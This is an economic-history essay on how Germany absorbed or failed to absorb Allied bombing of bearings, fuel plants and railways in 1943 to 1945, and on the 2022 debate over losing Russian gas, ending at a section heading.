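The country in the example can build $100 million of tanks with $2.5 million of bearings. If bombers destroy half the bearings, it can build only $50 million of tanks, however much steel and labour it has. Destroying $1.25 million of bearings therefore prevents the production of tanks worth forty times as much. By this reasoning, the best target is a cheap part that is used in many weapons and made in few factories. Ball bearings and synthetic oil became the standard examples.

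### The ball-bearing raids

Aircraft engines, tanks and machine tools all contain ball bearings, which let shafts turn with little friction. In 1943, plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. American bombers attacked them that August and October. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, Schweinfurt's output in September was 35 per cent of its level before the first raid. If output at the other plants was unchanged, Germany was making about a third fewer bearings than before. Under a fixed-proportions model, aircraft and tank output would have fallen by a similar share.

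After the war the Survey's staff examined the industry's records and questioned the officials who had run it. They found no evidence of "any measurable effect on essential war production", but they thought the planners had been right that Germany could not fight without bearings. The planners' mistake was to expect that removing a third of the supply would be enough to reduce war production.

Olson discussed the case in a 1962 article on how the Allies chose their targets. According to Olson, as summarised by Harrison (2020) in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, Germany had more than enough ball bearings before the raids, so manufacturers used them for many inessential purposes. Harrison adds in his VoxEU column that plain bearings, which are smooth sleeves around the shaft with no balls, would have worked in a high proportion of these uses. When ball bearings became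 scarce, manufacturers fitted plain ones wherever they could and kept the remaining ball bearings for the weapons that had no alternative. The Germans also drew on large stocks and moved workers and equipment from other employment to rebuild the lost capacity. The Americans had lost so many aircraft that they did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

An example with invented figures shows how these responses reinforce one another. A country makes and uses 100 crates of bearings a month, 75 of them where nothing else will work, and has 60 more in store. A raid cuts production to 67 crates a month. If consumption doesn't change, the store shrinks by 33 crates a month and runs out in less than two months. If the government reserves bearings for the uses where nothing else will work, the store shrinks by 8 crates a month and lasts more than seven months, which may be long enough to rebuild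 the factory.

The Schweinfurt case refutes the fixed-proportions forecast more clearly than it shows that reallocation helped, because stocks, plain bearings and rebuilding would each have helped even if officials had not redirected any supplies.

A real effect can also be too small to see in production totals. The index of German arms production rose from 100 in early 1942 to over 230 in mid-1943, then stopped growing until early 1944. Both 1943 raids on the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt took place during this pause. The historian Adam Tooze attributes the pause to the Battle of the Ruhr, a British offensive against towns and dams in Germany's main industrial region from March to July 1943. Harrison thinks the causes were more complicated. Aircraft production accounted for much of the slowdown, partly because bombs had destroyed the main aluminium processing plant, far from the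 Ruhr, and partly because the industry was dispersing its factories. Neither explanation involves a bearing shortage, but a small loss from one could have gone unnoticed among the other losses. Harrison says that measuring it would take a model of the whole German war economy, which nobody has built.

### Speer's objection

Albert Speer thought much more highly of bearings as a target. He claimed in his memoirs that if the Allies had attacked all the bearing plants at once and kept attacking them, arms production would have weakened badly within two months and stopped within four.

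Speer was describing an attack that never took place, so his claim does not contradict the Survey's findings on the raids that did. It is also consistent with Olson's reasoning, because Olson limited his argument to partial losses and Speer was forecasting the result of a nearly total one. In the invented example, raids that cut monthly production from 100 crates to 20 would leave the essential uses short by 55 crates a month, and the store would be empty in little more than a month.

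If Speer was right, the Americans chose a good target but attacked it too lightly. They aimed only about 0.5 per cent of the air war's bombs at bearing plants. But they could not have done much more in 1943, when they lost 62 of 228 bombers in the October raid alone. Keeping every plant out of action for months is also a far less attractive plan than the original one, in which a few raids would have been enough.

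Speer's testimony also needs some caution. Harrison and Voth find it hard to identify any German source with a clear reason to tell the truth. Speer told Allied interrogators that arms output in 1944 would have been 30 to 40 per cent higher without bombing. Harrison questions the claim's factual basis and Speer's motives for making it. Speer knew the arms industry better than any Allied analyst, but his record as its minister would look more impressive the closer the industry had come to ruin.

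The Allies attacked aircraft plants more heavily than bearing plants. They dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants in the last week of February 1944, and in that and the following weeks they hit every known aircraft plant in Germany. Yet the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. In all of 1944 it reportedly accepted 39,807, compared with 15,596 in 1942. The bombers had mostly attacked plants that made airframes, where the industry had much unused capacity, rather than engine plants, where it had less. The aircraft industry's recovery counts somewhat against Speer's belief that heavy, repeated attacks of this kind would have been fatal to bearing production, although bearing plants may have been harder to replace.

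### Two surveys of the damage

The Secretary of War established the Survey in November 1944, following a directive from President Roosevelt, while the bombing continued. Franklin D'Olier, an insurance executive, chaired it, and it had places for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its staff included the economists John Kenneth Galbraith, who was one of its directors, and Nicholas Kaldor.

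The Survey's staff inspected several hundred plants, towns and districts, and questioned thousands of Germans, including almost all the surviving political and military leaders. They also collected company and government records, and produced about two hundred detailed reports. They could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory, and some aircraft production had moved east to escape the bombing.

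The British Bombing Survey Unit was about a tenth of the size of the American survey and borrowed much of its data. The unit's report stayed secret until 1956 and unpublished until 1998. Harrison considers its statistical work better than the Americans' in some respects, but less independent. The unit's leader, the scientist Solly Zuckerman, had spent part of the war arguing for attacks on railways, so he had a reason to find that attacks on towns had achieved little.

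The Americans estimated how many months of output each of ten bombed cities had lost. They calculated that together the ten had lost 2.71 per cent of a year's German production to 39,900 tons of bombs, or about 0.07 per cent per thousand tons. They then applied this rate to all the bombs dropped on German towns. This assumes that every ton did the same damage whenever and wherever it fell. If later raids mostly hit ruins, the method overstates the losses of 1944. The estimate also covers all production, so it doesn't show how much of the loss fell on arms.

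To separate the two, the British compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 largely untouched ones. Harrison and Voth present the British results for Germany as a whole alongside the American ones.

| Loss of output to raids on towns | American estimate, all production | British estimate, all industry | British estimate, war industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1943, first half | 9.0% (whole year) | 3.5% | 3.3% |
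| 1943, second half | | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| 1944, first half | 17.0% (whole year) | 5.7% | 2.4% |

The American figure for 1944 includes the second half of the year, when bombing was much heavier, so it is not directly comparable with the British figure, which covers only the first half. The American and British figures for 1943 are fairly close.

The British also estimated how much every war plant could have produced each quarter. Until March 1943 the Allies dropped an average of 7,000 tons of bombs a quarter on economic targets, and German arms output matched its estimated potential. Over the next fifteen months the average rose to 81,000 tons a quarter, and output fell short of its potential by an average of 16 index points. The index was between about 230 and a little over 300, so the loss was roughly 5 to 7 per cent.

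### Why the gap between the two losses matters

In the British comparison, output rose in both groups of towns, but in the bombed towns total output fell 13.7 per cent behind that of the other group, while war production fell only 6 per cent behind. A bomber crew aiming at a town by night could not distinguish a shell factory from a furniture workshop, so if every firm had lost only what the bombs destroyed, the two figures should have been about equal.

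Total output fell short by 13.7 per cent but war production by only 6 per cent, so civilian output must have fallen short by more than 13.7 per cent. If half of a typical town's output was for the war, the civilian shortfall was 21.4 per cent, more than three times the shortfall in war production. The most likely reason is that managers and officials moved workers, materials and machines from civilian orders to military ones after the raids.

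The comparison of bombed and untouched towns is more direct evidence of reallocation than the rise in national arms output. New factories or supplies from conquered countries could have raised national output even if nothing had shifted out of civilian production. Those factors affected both groups of towns alike, so the comparison largely removes their influence.

Factory location could explain part of the gap. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey noted that industrial plants usually stood on the edges of German cities and often escaped serious damage. If large arms factories were on the outskirts while workshops for civilian goods were mostly in the burnt-out centres, bombing would have hurt war production less than civilian production even without reallocation.

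The changes over time suggest that this is not the whole explanation. In the first half of 1943 war industry lost almost as large a share of its output as industry in general, but a year later it lost less than half as large a share. Most factories had stayed where they were, which fits the British view that the Germans had learned to divert the damage. But the Allies had also moved from concentrating on the Ruhr in the spring of 1943, where heavy industry was hard to separate from arms production, to bombing many other kinds of town. This change in targets is difficult to allow for because the details of the British calculation remain unpublished.

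The comparison also misses losses that spread beyond the bombed towns. If a raid on one town cut off parts to a factory in another, output fell in both towns, so the difference between them understates the damage.

The production figures also don't show how many weapons reached the fighting fronts. They include anti-aircraft guns in Berlin as well as field guns in Russia. More than half of the 93,000 military aircraft that Germany built after 1941 were fighters. Speer recalled that in 1944 air defence took between a fifth and a half of the output of various kinds of weapons, heavy ammunition and optical and electronic equipment. The raids therefore deprived the German armies of more than the loss of output suggests, although Harrison classes this diversion as ordinary rather than economic warfare.

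### The dispute over slack

Galbraith, Kaldor and their colleagues thought that Germany withstood the bombing because it had only half mobilised for war. In their account, Hitler planned a series of short campaigns and was so confident of beating the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in arms production in September 1941. Germany made fewer arms than Britain in 1940 and 1941. Even later, much of German industry ran a single shift, relatively few women entered the factories, and the average working week was shorter than in Britain. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey added that civilian consumption was high in the early years, and that households and shops had large stocks of goods. Factories could replace bombed machines with idle ones and put many people to work on repairs with little loss of essential production.

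Burton Klein, an American economist, developed this view in *Germany's Economic Preparations for War* (1959). Harrison and Voth reprint his national accounts, which show annual government spending rising by 64 billion Reichsmarks between 1939 and 1943, at 1939 prices. His figures also show where the extra resources came from.

| Source of the extra government spending | Billion Reichsmarks a year | Share |
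|---|---|---|
| Higher German output | 21 | 33% |
| Higher net imports, much of them from occupied countries | 20 | 31% |
| Lower civilian consumption | 14 | 22% |
| Lower investment | 9 | 14% |

On these figures German civilians provided less than a quarter of the increase. The British survey's figures on consumer spending also support Klein's view for the early years. By 1941 real spending had fallen 10 per cent from its 1939 level in Germany and 19 per cent in Britain. The gap narrowed to 2 percentage points in 1942 and widened to 5 in 1943, but by 1944 Germans had cut back further than the British, by 27 per cent compared with 23.

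Later historians have rejected much of this picture. Richard Overy argued that Germany prepared for a long war and converted its economy early but managed the conversion badly, so arms output was low because of waste, not civilian comfort. In May 1939 Hitler said that everyone should try for a short war but that the government must also prepare for one of ten to fifteen years (Broadberry and Harrison take the remark from Overy). Overy also pointed out that many German women already worked before the war, often on farms, which left fewer to recruit. Tooze similarly describes a country of modest means that mobilised hard from the start.

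Christoph Buchheim rejected the idea that German civilians lived well, calling it a myth in the title of his 2010 article. Ration figures support his view. Rations for a member of a German worker's family fell by about a fifth before the heavy bombing began, from 2,435 calories a day in the first year of the war to 1,928 in the third. Many families bought extra food on the black market, but it was expensive and illegal. Living standards were already poor before the war because rearmament had held them down in the 1930s. A 10 per cent cut in 1941 may therefore have hurt Germans as much as a larger cut hurt the British.

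Klein also seems to have underestimated investment. He put Germany's total gross investment from 1941 to 1943 at 19 billion Reichsmarks in current prices, but the economic historian Jonas Scherner later found 19.1 billion in industrial plant and equipment alone. Building so many factories left Germany with fewer idle resources than Klein thought, and the finished factories would explain part of the later rise in arms output.

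Slack can mean spare capacity or a cushion of other production that can be switched to arms, and the difference matters for Olson's argument. If a raid destroys a machine, the manager can run a second shift on another that used to stand idle at night. Output then recovers without any reallocation, and no other product suffers. The manager could instead draw on the cushion by switching a machine from prams to shell cases, but then somebody goes without a pram. The more idle machines Germany had, the less we can infer about reallocation from its arms output.

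If Germany had little idle capacity, it could not have absorbed the bombing with little sacrifice. This would strengthen the claim that it protected arms production at the expense of other uses, because the resources that kept arms output up must have come from somewhere. But with fewer idle machines to use first, Germany would have had to divert resources from those other uses as soon as losses occurred, and would have run out of resources to divert sooner.

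Harrison largely agrees. He accepts the criticism of the view that Germany was only half mobilised, and argues that an economy already committed to the war could still adapt by pulling in resources from elsewhere. But five years later, he and Voth wrote that Germany had kept considerable slack until 1944. The two statements are easier to reconcile if slack means resources that still served civilians rather than idle machines.

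Olson's account of bearings depends least on this dispute. Engineers choose parts partly by what is plentiful, so even an economy with no idle workers or machines may use ball bearings where plain bearings would do.

### How far the arms boom was real

The German statistician Rolf Wagenführ compiled the index that shows arms output tripling between early 1942 and the summer of 1944. Scherner and Jochen Streb have called the boom partly a "mirage". As Harrison and Voth report their argument, the index served to promote Speer's reputation, concealed how much occupied Europe had contributed, and emphasised large, expensive weapons while quality and reliability declined. The starting date may also make Speer's record look better, because early 1942 came only a few months after Hitler had ordered his cuts. Harrison and Voth still consider the achievement real to a considerable extent.

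The United States Strategic Bombing Survey recorded that the German air force accepted 3,375 fighters in September 1944, the highest monthly figure of the war, but only a minority of the new planes appeared in combat. The Survey could not find out what had happened to the rest. It suggested that they might have been lost on the way to their bases, destroyed on the ground, or grounded for lack of fuel or pilots, and that some might have existed only in the statistics. It also thought that the staff in charge of fighter production might have sacrificed quality and spare parts to raise the number of planes.

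The tripling of the arms output index under bombing does not show that the bombing did no harm, because the index exaggerates the growth and part of the real growth came from factories outside Germany. Exaggeration is less of a problem when comparing bombed towns with the rest. If managers everywhere exaggerated by the same percentage, the effect cancels out. It would distort the comparison only if managers in bombed towns exaggerated more, which is possible because they had more losses to hide.

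### Who bore the cost

The displacement effect shifts the losses from an attack onto people outside the regime's circle of power. Broadberry and Harrison explain that a government under attack still has the money and coercive power to compensate its own officials and enterprises by leaving less for everyone else. Attackers have sometimes tried to spare ordinary people by targeting only arms plants or a regime's income, but the regime then replaces what it has lost by taking resources from those same people.

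Reallocation moves a scarce input to another use, while displacement shifts the resulting hardship onto someone else. The two usually happen together, as when fuel goes to an arms factory and a family goes without heat. But a regime can also displace hardship by taking a resource the attacker did not attack. In the year to November 1944, the German authorities used more than 70 per cent of the available building materials to relocate bombed or threatened factories. House-building stopped, although by the end of the war two-fifths of the urban housing in western Germany and West Berlin lay in ruins.

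The German government gave miners and others in heavy work larger rations than clerks, because the war depended more directly on their strength. Farming families ate what they grew. By the end of 1944, the protein in rations had fallen to 87 per cent of average 1937 consumption for a heavy worker's family and to about 76 per cent for an ordinary worker's family.

Foreigners had even less protection. Germany brought in more than 7 million of them, many by force, and by 1944 they made up a fifth of the civilian workforce in industry, transport and agriculture. Their labour let managers assign large numbers of people to clearing rubble with little loss of essential production. Klein's figures show that supplies from abroad paid for more of the growth in government spending than German civilians' sacrifices did. Much of the spare resources that protected German arms production therefore came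 from other countries, and an attacker who studied only German households would have underestimated them.

Hunger and sickness were one limit on displacement. In the towns of Bavaria, one of the few regions with surviving records, the death rate rose from 122 per 10,000 in 1943 to 191 in 1944, although air raids may account for some of the increase. In the Bavarian countryside, it rose only from 127 to 145.

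The government's fear of its own people also limited how much it shifted from civilian to military production. German leaders remembered the hunger, strikes and revolution of 1918. After British raids destroyed about a third of Hamburg's houses in the summer of 1943, Speer told Hitler that more attacks of that kind might bring a rapid end to the war. The authorities increased production of furniture and textiles for people who had lost their homes, which returned to civilians some resources the war effort could have used.

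The regime's fears about morale may have been exaggerated. The Survey's interviewers found that bombing made Germans lose faith in victory and in their leaders, but that they mostly kept working. More recent research by Voth and three colleagues found more active opposition. Courts recorded resistance in 12 per cent of bombed towns and in fewer than 2 per cent of towns that were not bombed. Large cities attracted both bombers and political opponents, which may explain some of the difference. Whatever the true risk of revolt, Harrison and Voth conclude that by 1944 fear for morale kept the regime from taking more from civilians. Civilians could therefore have given up more than the government dared to take.

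## German fuel and railways, 1944 to 1945: where reallocation ran out

In 1944 the Allies bombed two targets whose losses the German government could not offset by taking more from civilians. From May they bombed the plants that made Germany's fuel, and from September they heavily attacked the railways that carried most of its freight. By December, German tanks were running out of fuel in battle and arms production had begun to collapse.

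### An input with little to spare

Germany had more than enough ball bearings before the raids of 1943, but it was short of oil throughout the war. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) calls the oil supply a controlling factor in military operations. Lorries carried less than 3 per cent of commercial freight, which suggests that civilian transport had little fuel left to give up.

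Germany had coal but little oil, and it had also already made the obvious substitution by building plants to turn coal into fuel. They did this mostly by hydrogenation, which combines coal with hydrogen under high pressure. By 1944, 13 synthetic plants and three small new ones were its main source of fuel and its only source of aviation petrol. *German Oil Production*, a report that draws on papers from the office of a manager at the Leuna plant, also calls the hydrogenation plants' share of aviation fuel "overwhelming". Oil fields in Romania and Hungary had supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943.

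Synthetic fuel protected Germany against a naval blockade but left its fuel supply vulnerable to bombing, because that supply depended on a few enormous plants within range of Allied aircraft. If those plants stopped, engineers had no other substitute ready.

American bombers first attacked the plants on 12 May 1944 and returned on 28 May. The main offensive followed the Normandy landings in June, and by July the Allies had hit every major plant.

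| 1944 | Output of synthetic fuel plants (tons a month) | Aviation petrol from these plants (tons a month) |
|---|---|---|
| April | 316,000 | 175,000 |
| June | 107,000 | |
| July | | 30,000 |
| September | 17,000 | 5,000 |

The April total comes from Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production*, and the other figures come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. In an interview with the Allied intelligence committee CIOS, Paul Schneider, a director of German fuel production, gave a similar figure for April's aviation fuel, about 180,000 tons.

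By September the plants had lost 95 per cent of their output. The invented fuel country had a cushion of at most 75 per cent, so a 95 per cent cut would leave its arms factories with 5 of the 25 units they needed, even if they got all the remaining fuel.

Romania might have made up some of the loss. A raid on its refineries at Ploesti in August 1943 had done only limited harm, and deliveries to Germany grew until April 1944. New raids and mines in the Danube then reduced them, and in August Soviet troops occupied the country. *Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry* (Parramore, 2012) describes a revisionist view that the loss of territory, rather than bombing, ended German fuel production. The timing is evidence against this view for aviation petrol, because production had already fallen by 83 per cent by July and none of it had ever come from Romania. The loss of territory mattered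 more for other fuels.

### Bombing faster than repair

Hitler's government reacted as it had after the bearing raids. It put one official, Edmund Geilenberg, in charge and gave him priority for workers and materials. He used as many as 350,000 workers to repair the synthetic fuel plants, disperse them and build new ones underground. But the plants were too large and intricate to split up easily, and the war ended before the underground programme was complete.

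Repairs could still be very quick. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey used plant records to trace the repeated shutdowns of Leuna, the largest plant.

| Attacks on Leuna, 1944 | Production resumed | Output later reached (share of capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | about 10 days later | partial |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75%, early July |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53%, 19 July |
| 20 July | about 23 July | 35%, 27 July |
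| Seven dates from 28 July to 7 October | 14 October | 28%, 20 November |
| Six more in November and December | | 15%, January 1945 |

Workers kept restarting the plant, but each time its output reached a lower peak before the bombers returned. Output averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. The bearing factories at Schweinfurt, by contrast, had four months to recover after their second raid.

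The Allies could return so often because German fighters had become much less dangerous. Harrison and Voth report that British bombers dropped barely 50 tons for each aircraft lost during most of 1941 and 1942, but almost 500 by the autumn of 1944. The Allies also had a good idea of when to go back. Ehlers's study of bomb damage assessment, *BDA* (2005), argues that accurate intelligence on each raid's results was crucial to choosing the next target.

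The bombing effort was still enormous. Leuna took 18,328 tons of bombs, 50% more than the entire bearing industry received during the war. Maxwell Air Force Base counts 651 attacks and 208,566 tons of bombs across all oil targets.

### Weapons without fuel

From May 1944 Germany used more oil than it produced, and within six months it had practically exhausted its stocks. The armed forces had to take fuel from some activities to keep others going. In August the final running-in of new aircraft engines fell from two hours to half an hour. The air force also cut pilot training further.

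Training was a poor place to save fuel, because the air force needed new pilots almost at once. The fighter pilot Johannes Steinhoff, quoted on a Canisius University history blog, remembered "virtually drowning in aircraft" while the training schools received almost no fuel. He said that by late 1944 the average young pilot flew only two missions before he died. Lack of fuel was only one reason for these losses. *Defeat*, a chapter on the German air force in 1944, points out that the air battles of February and March had gone far towards giving the Allies control of the air before the first raid on the synthetic fuel plants.

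The fixed-proportions model wrongly predicted the effects of a bearing shortage, but it describes these months quite well, because a fighter cannot fly without petrol, whereas a factory may find another kind of bearing. Arms statistics therefore leave out much of the damage. Germany's air force accepted a record number of fighters in September 1944, when aviation petrol fell to 5,000 tons. In January 1945, lack of petrol led the industry to almost stop building aircraft other than jets.

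German production of tanks and other armoured vehicles reached its wartime peak in December 1944, at 1,854 that month. The German army attacked in the Ardennes the same month without enough fuel, hoping to capture Allied stocks. It failed to capture them and lost many armoured units when they ran out of fuel. Early in 1945, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against the Russians at a bridgehead on the Vistula, but the tanks ran out of petrol and the Russians overran them.

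The raids also removed several inputs at once. Two of the synthetic plants made 60 per cent of Germany's nitrogen and 40 per cent of its methanol, and high explosives required both. Diverting nitrogen from farms could not help an explosives factory without methanol. The largest synthetic rubber plant closed because it depended on hydrogen from Leuna. Rubber output fell to about a sixth of its wartime peak, but the Survey's staff found no sign that the shortage limited arms production before the war ended.

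### Why railways are a different kind of target

A government can save fuel for its tanks by refusing it to taxis. It also needs a train if it wants to send an arms factory coal that would have heated homes. Damage to the railways therefore weakens an economy's response to every other shortage.

Harrison and Voth contrast this reasoning with Leontief's table, which left out the distances between industries. Other planners studied how coal and ore reached German factories and how finished weapons reached the fronts. Air Marshal Arthur Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy for the invasion of France, became their most senior British supporter.

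At first, the German railways had spare lines and yards, and they took locomotives and wagons from occupied countries. Rivers and canals carried between 21 and 26 per cent of all freight. The transport system generally coped until the spring of 1944.

In September and October 1944 the Allies bombed German bridges, track, moving trains and marshalling yards, where railwaymen sort wagons into new trains. On 23 September they cut two canals that linked the Ruhr with the north coast and central Germany. By mid-October a bomb had set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne, blocking the Rhine. With these waterways cut, barges could not take over much of the railways' work. Germany loaded about 900,000 railway wagons in the week ending 19 August, 700,000 in the last week of October, 550,000 in the week before Christmas and only 214,000 in the first week of March 1945, 76 per cent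 fewer than in August.

Military traffic had priority and made up a growing share of what still moved. But officials could not freely choose which other goods to move. Components and finished products usually travelled in small lots that had to pass through the marshalling yards, so they were among the first to be delayed, and even a high-priority factory could be left waiting for one wagon of parts. Coal, which filled whole trains, was disrupted less. EUCMH's *Bf 109s in Wiener Neustadt Airplane factory* (2022) cites a German supply officer who said that journeys took six to eight weeks by the end of 1944 and that the railways could handle only complete trains.

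The authorities also lost track of shipments. Couriers travelled with tanks so that they could get off and report the train's location when it stopped. National steel output fell by 61 per cent between July and December 1944, yet some industries still had what the United States Strategic Bombing Survey considered comfortable or even generous stocks of steel at the end of the war. Firms elsewhere could make little use of those stocks if no train could move them.

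Germany had made matters worse by scattering its factories in response to earlier raids. The factories were harder to bomb but depended more on deliveries from one another. Harrison and Voth note that the dispersed plants also had to hold larger stocks in case trains were late.

Rail damage and coal shortages then made each other worse, because coal made up about 40 per cent of rail traffic and also fuelled the locomotives. The railway division around Essen, which handled most of the Ruhr's coal, provided 21,400 coal wagons a day at the beginning of 1944, about 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 in January 1945. The railways confiscated coal from their own customers, but their reserves still fell from 18 days' supply in October to about four and a half in February. By March, locomotives in parts of southern Germany stood idle for lack of coal.

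### From fewer trains to fewer weapons

The British Bombing Survey Unit compared wagon loadings in 31 railway districts during 1944. National loadings fell steeply from August, and the entire fall was in the 23 districts under heavy air attack. A national shortage of workers or of goods to carry would probably have reduced traffic in the other eight too, so bombing is the most likely cause.

The comparison is imperfect. The heavily attacked districts included Essen, in the Ruhr, while the spared ones included Oppeln, far to the east. If the attacked districts were generally closer to the western front, the fighting may have disrupted some of their traffic. Trains may also have detoured through the spared districts, which would have hidden losses there. Zuckerman's wartime support for attacks on railways is another reason for caution.

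The evidence that railway disruption reduced arms output is weaker. Harrison and Voth report that over the last ten months of the war, arms output appeared to fall one or two months after wagon loadings did. Such a delay would be expected if factories were using up their stocks of coal and parts. The order also makes it unlikely that wagon loadings fell mainly because factories had less to send. But this is a single national decline, and in the same months the Allies were bombing fuel plants and towns more heavily, which could also have reduced arms output.

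The American Survey reached a similar conclusion from German railway and production records. It calls the attack on transport the "decisive blow" and finds that output fell sharply in nearly all industries in December, about three months after the heaviest raids on the railways began.

### Three phases of the bombing war

Harrison and Voth combine the evidence from the whole war in a table of three phases, which they describe as a conjecture.

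| Period | Bombs on economic targets (tons a quarter) | Of which on transport | Arms output lost (index points a quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1941 to March 1943 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| April 1943 to June 1944 | 81,000 | 27,000 | 16 |
| July 1944 to March 1945 | 285,000 | 113,000 | 123 |

An index point is 1 per cent of average monthly output in January and February 1942. The loss is measured against the British estimate of potential output. Between the second and third periods, the tonnage of bombs grew three and a half times and the loss nearly eightfold, so each ton was associated with about twice as much lost output. The invented fuel country showed the same pattern once its cushion was gone.

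Better aim and weaker air defences could also have made each ton of bombs more destructive. And Harrison and Voth chose the periods partly based on production. The second period begins when output first fell short of its potential, and the third when output began to fall. The losses would therefore differ between periods even if something other than bombing had caused them.

The weight of the bombing may have mattered as much as the choice of targets. The Allies dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944, compared with 150,700 in all of 1943, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey thought that attacks on some targets with disappointing results in 1943 would have achieved far more at the later scale. But heavier attacks did not succeed everywhere. The Allies stepped up raids on tank plants from August to October 1944, yet monthly output rose from 1,616 vehicles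 in August to the December peak.

### Other explanations for the collapse

Germany was losing territory as its production fell. The British allowed for this when estimating potential output, and found that the potential of the remaining territory began to fall only in early 1945, months after actual output did. Lost territory explains more of the decline in steel, accounting for about 490,000 tons of the 1,570,000-ton fall in monthly output between July and December.

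Harrison and Voth give more weight to the exhaustion of civilians. The daily ration for a member of a worker's family fell from 1,981 calories in 1943–44 to 1,671 in 1944–45, and they conclude that households had nothing more to give up. The American investigators thought food had remained nutritionally adequate and that Germans worked efficiently as long as they had the physical means. Exhaustion would also have affected the whole country, whereas rail traffic fell only in the bombed districts. Exhaustion is a better explanation for Germany's inability to make up its losses than for their sudden growth.

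Defeat at the front is the hardest cause to separate from the others. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes the autumn of 1944 in the west as a disappointment for the Allies and says that the Ardennes attack delayed their plans by at least six weeks. German industry declined while the western armies were advancing slowly, so it did not collapse simply because they overran it. But the fighting still used up weapons and fuel that Germany had to replace, and the Allied armies broke through before the full effects of the economic collapse had reached the front.

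### Complementary force

Broadberry and Harrison consider combat a necessary complement to economic attack. Combat destroys the strength an adversary has now, while economic attack reduces what it will have later. Germany faced both in 1944, when it had to replace heavy battlefield losses just as it was losing the fuel and transport it needed to do so.

Military force also blocks other ways of relieving shortages. Earlier in the war, Germany had met shortages partly by conquering countries that had what it lacked. By the summer of 1944, its armies were retreating and could not capture new oil fields to replace Romania's.

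Broadberry and Harrison find no case in which economic warfare could have won a long war on its own. They judge that blockade alone would not have defeated Germany in the First World War, or even Japan in the Second, although Japan suffered far more from it. The historians Ehlers cites in support of strategic bombing also credit it in combination with land and sea power.

This is partly a judgement about wars that never happened, because countries in a long war nearly always fight as well as blockade each other. History therefore offers no clean test of cutting off supplies alone, though peacetime sanctions come closer. When the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy over its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935, Italy moved closer to Germany and continued the invasion. But the League's members barely enforced those sanctions, so their failure is weak evidence of what a complete cut-off would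 have done. In the rare cases where sanctions worked quickly and without violence, a small country with no powerful allies faced an overwhelming coalition, and the threat of force was enough.

### When reallocation fails

The contrast between the bearing raids and the later campaigns suggests four conditions that make reallocation fail.

- **Few uses left to cut.** German manufacturers could take ball bearings from unimportant machines, but the air force soon had to choose between training pilots and flying missions.
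- **No substitute.** Plain bearings could replace many ball bearings. Synthetic fuel was itself the replacement for imported oil, and Germany had nothing to replace it with on the same scale.
- **Damage faster than repair.** This depends on the attacker as well as the target. Leuna's workers could restart their plant within days, so the Allies needed enough aircraft, and enough control of the air, to keep coming back.
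- **An attack on the means of reallocating.** Stocks and low-priority users are no help if nobody can move goods from one place to another. Railways did this for coal and steel, but an economy also needs working markets or ration offices to decide where goods should go.

Fuel met the first three conditions, and the attack on the railways added the fourth. The two campaigns overlapped, so we cannot tell from the German case whether either would have been enough alone.

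Planners can also overestimate an adversary's ability to reallocate. The Allies never made a sustained attack on German power stations, partly because they believed the grid could make up for losses in one region with electricity from another. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that they were wrong. Germany's power supply had been precarious since the start of the war, and losing 45 large stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of its generating capacity.

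## Germany without Russian gas, 2022

Historians judge the bombing of Germany's fuel plants knowing how the war ended, but economists published forecasts of another German fuel shortage before it happened. They argued about it in the spring of 2022, just after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Germany bought about 55 per cent of its natural gas from Russia, and gas supplied more than a quarter of the country's energy. Ships could bring oil and coal from elsewhere, but Germany received its gas through pipelines and had no terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled until tankers can carry it. Some people wanted Germany to stop buying Russian gas as a sanction, and others feared that Russia would stop selling it.

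### Two sets of forecasts

On 7 March, less than two weeks after the invasion, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) estimated in *What if?* that losing Russian energy would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3 per cent in the short run. The nine economists wrote the paper in ten days. Their largest calculated loss was 2.3 per cent, which they rounded up to 3 to allow for effects their model left out. By comparison, GDP had fallen by 4.5 per cent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Later that month, Harrison cited the estimate in support of Olson's view that losing supplies does less damage than it first appears to.

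Others expected much worse. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) later collected the rival forecasts in *The Power of Substitution*. Moll and Schularick were among the nine, so they were also judging their own work. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, put the possible loss of GDP at 5.1 per cent, and a research institute financed by trade unions put it at 6 per cent. In a study for the trade union federation, the economist Tom Krebs forecast a loss of 8 or 12 per cent, depending on the scenario. The research firm Prognos forecast a loss of 12.7 per cent in a study for a business association. The head of an industry-financed institute warned that unemployment could rise by up to three million.

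Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemicals company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that did not work, and his government kept buying Russian gas.

The pessimists mostly feared a cascade. Without gas, glassworks would shut, there would be no bottles for medicines, and hospitals would run short. If every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, a 20 per cent loss of gas becomes a 20 per cent loss of glass, then of bottles, and finally of industrial output as a whole. American planners reasoned the same way when they targeted ball bearings in 1943.

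Bachmann and colleagues accepted that many plants could run only on gas, but argued that the economy as a whole was more flexible than its individual plants. A drug maker can import bottles, and output can shift from firms that need a lot of gas to firms that need little. The economist Hendrik Houthakker had shown in 1955 that a whole economy can behave as if inputs were fairly easy to replace, even if no firm in it can change its own mix of inputs.

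Business leaders had a motive to exaggerate, since their companies relied heavily on cheap Russian gas. Within months of Brudermüller's warning, BASF told investors that its main site at Ludwigshafen could keep operating on half its maximum gas demand.

### From a share of spending to a loss of output

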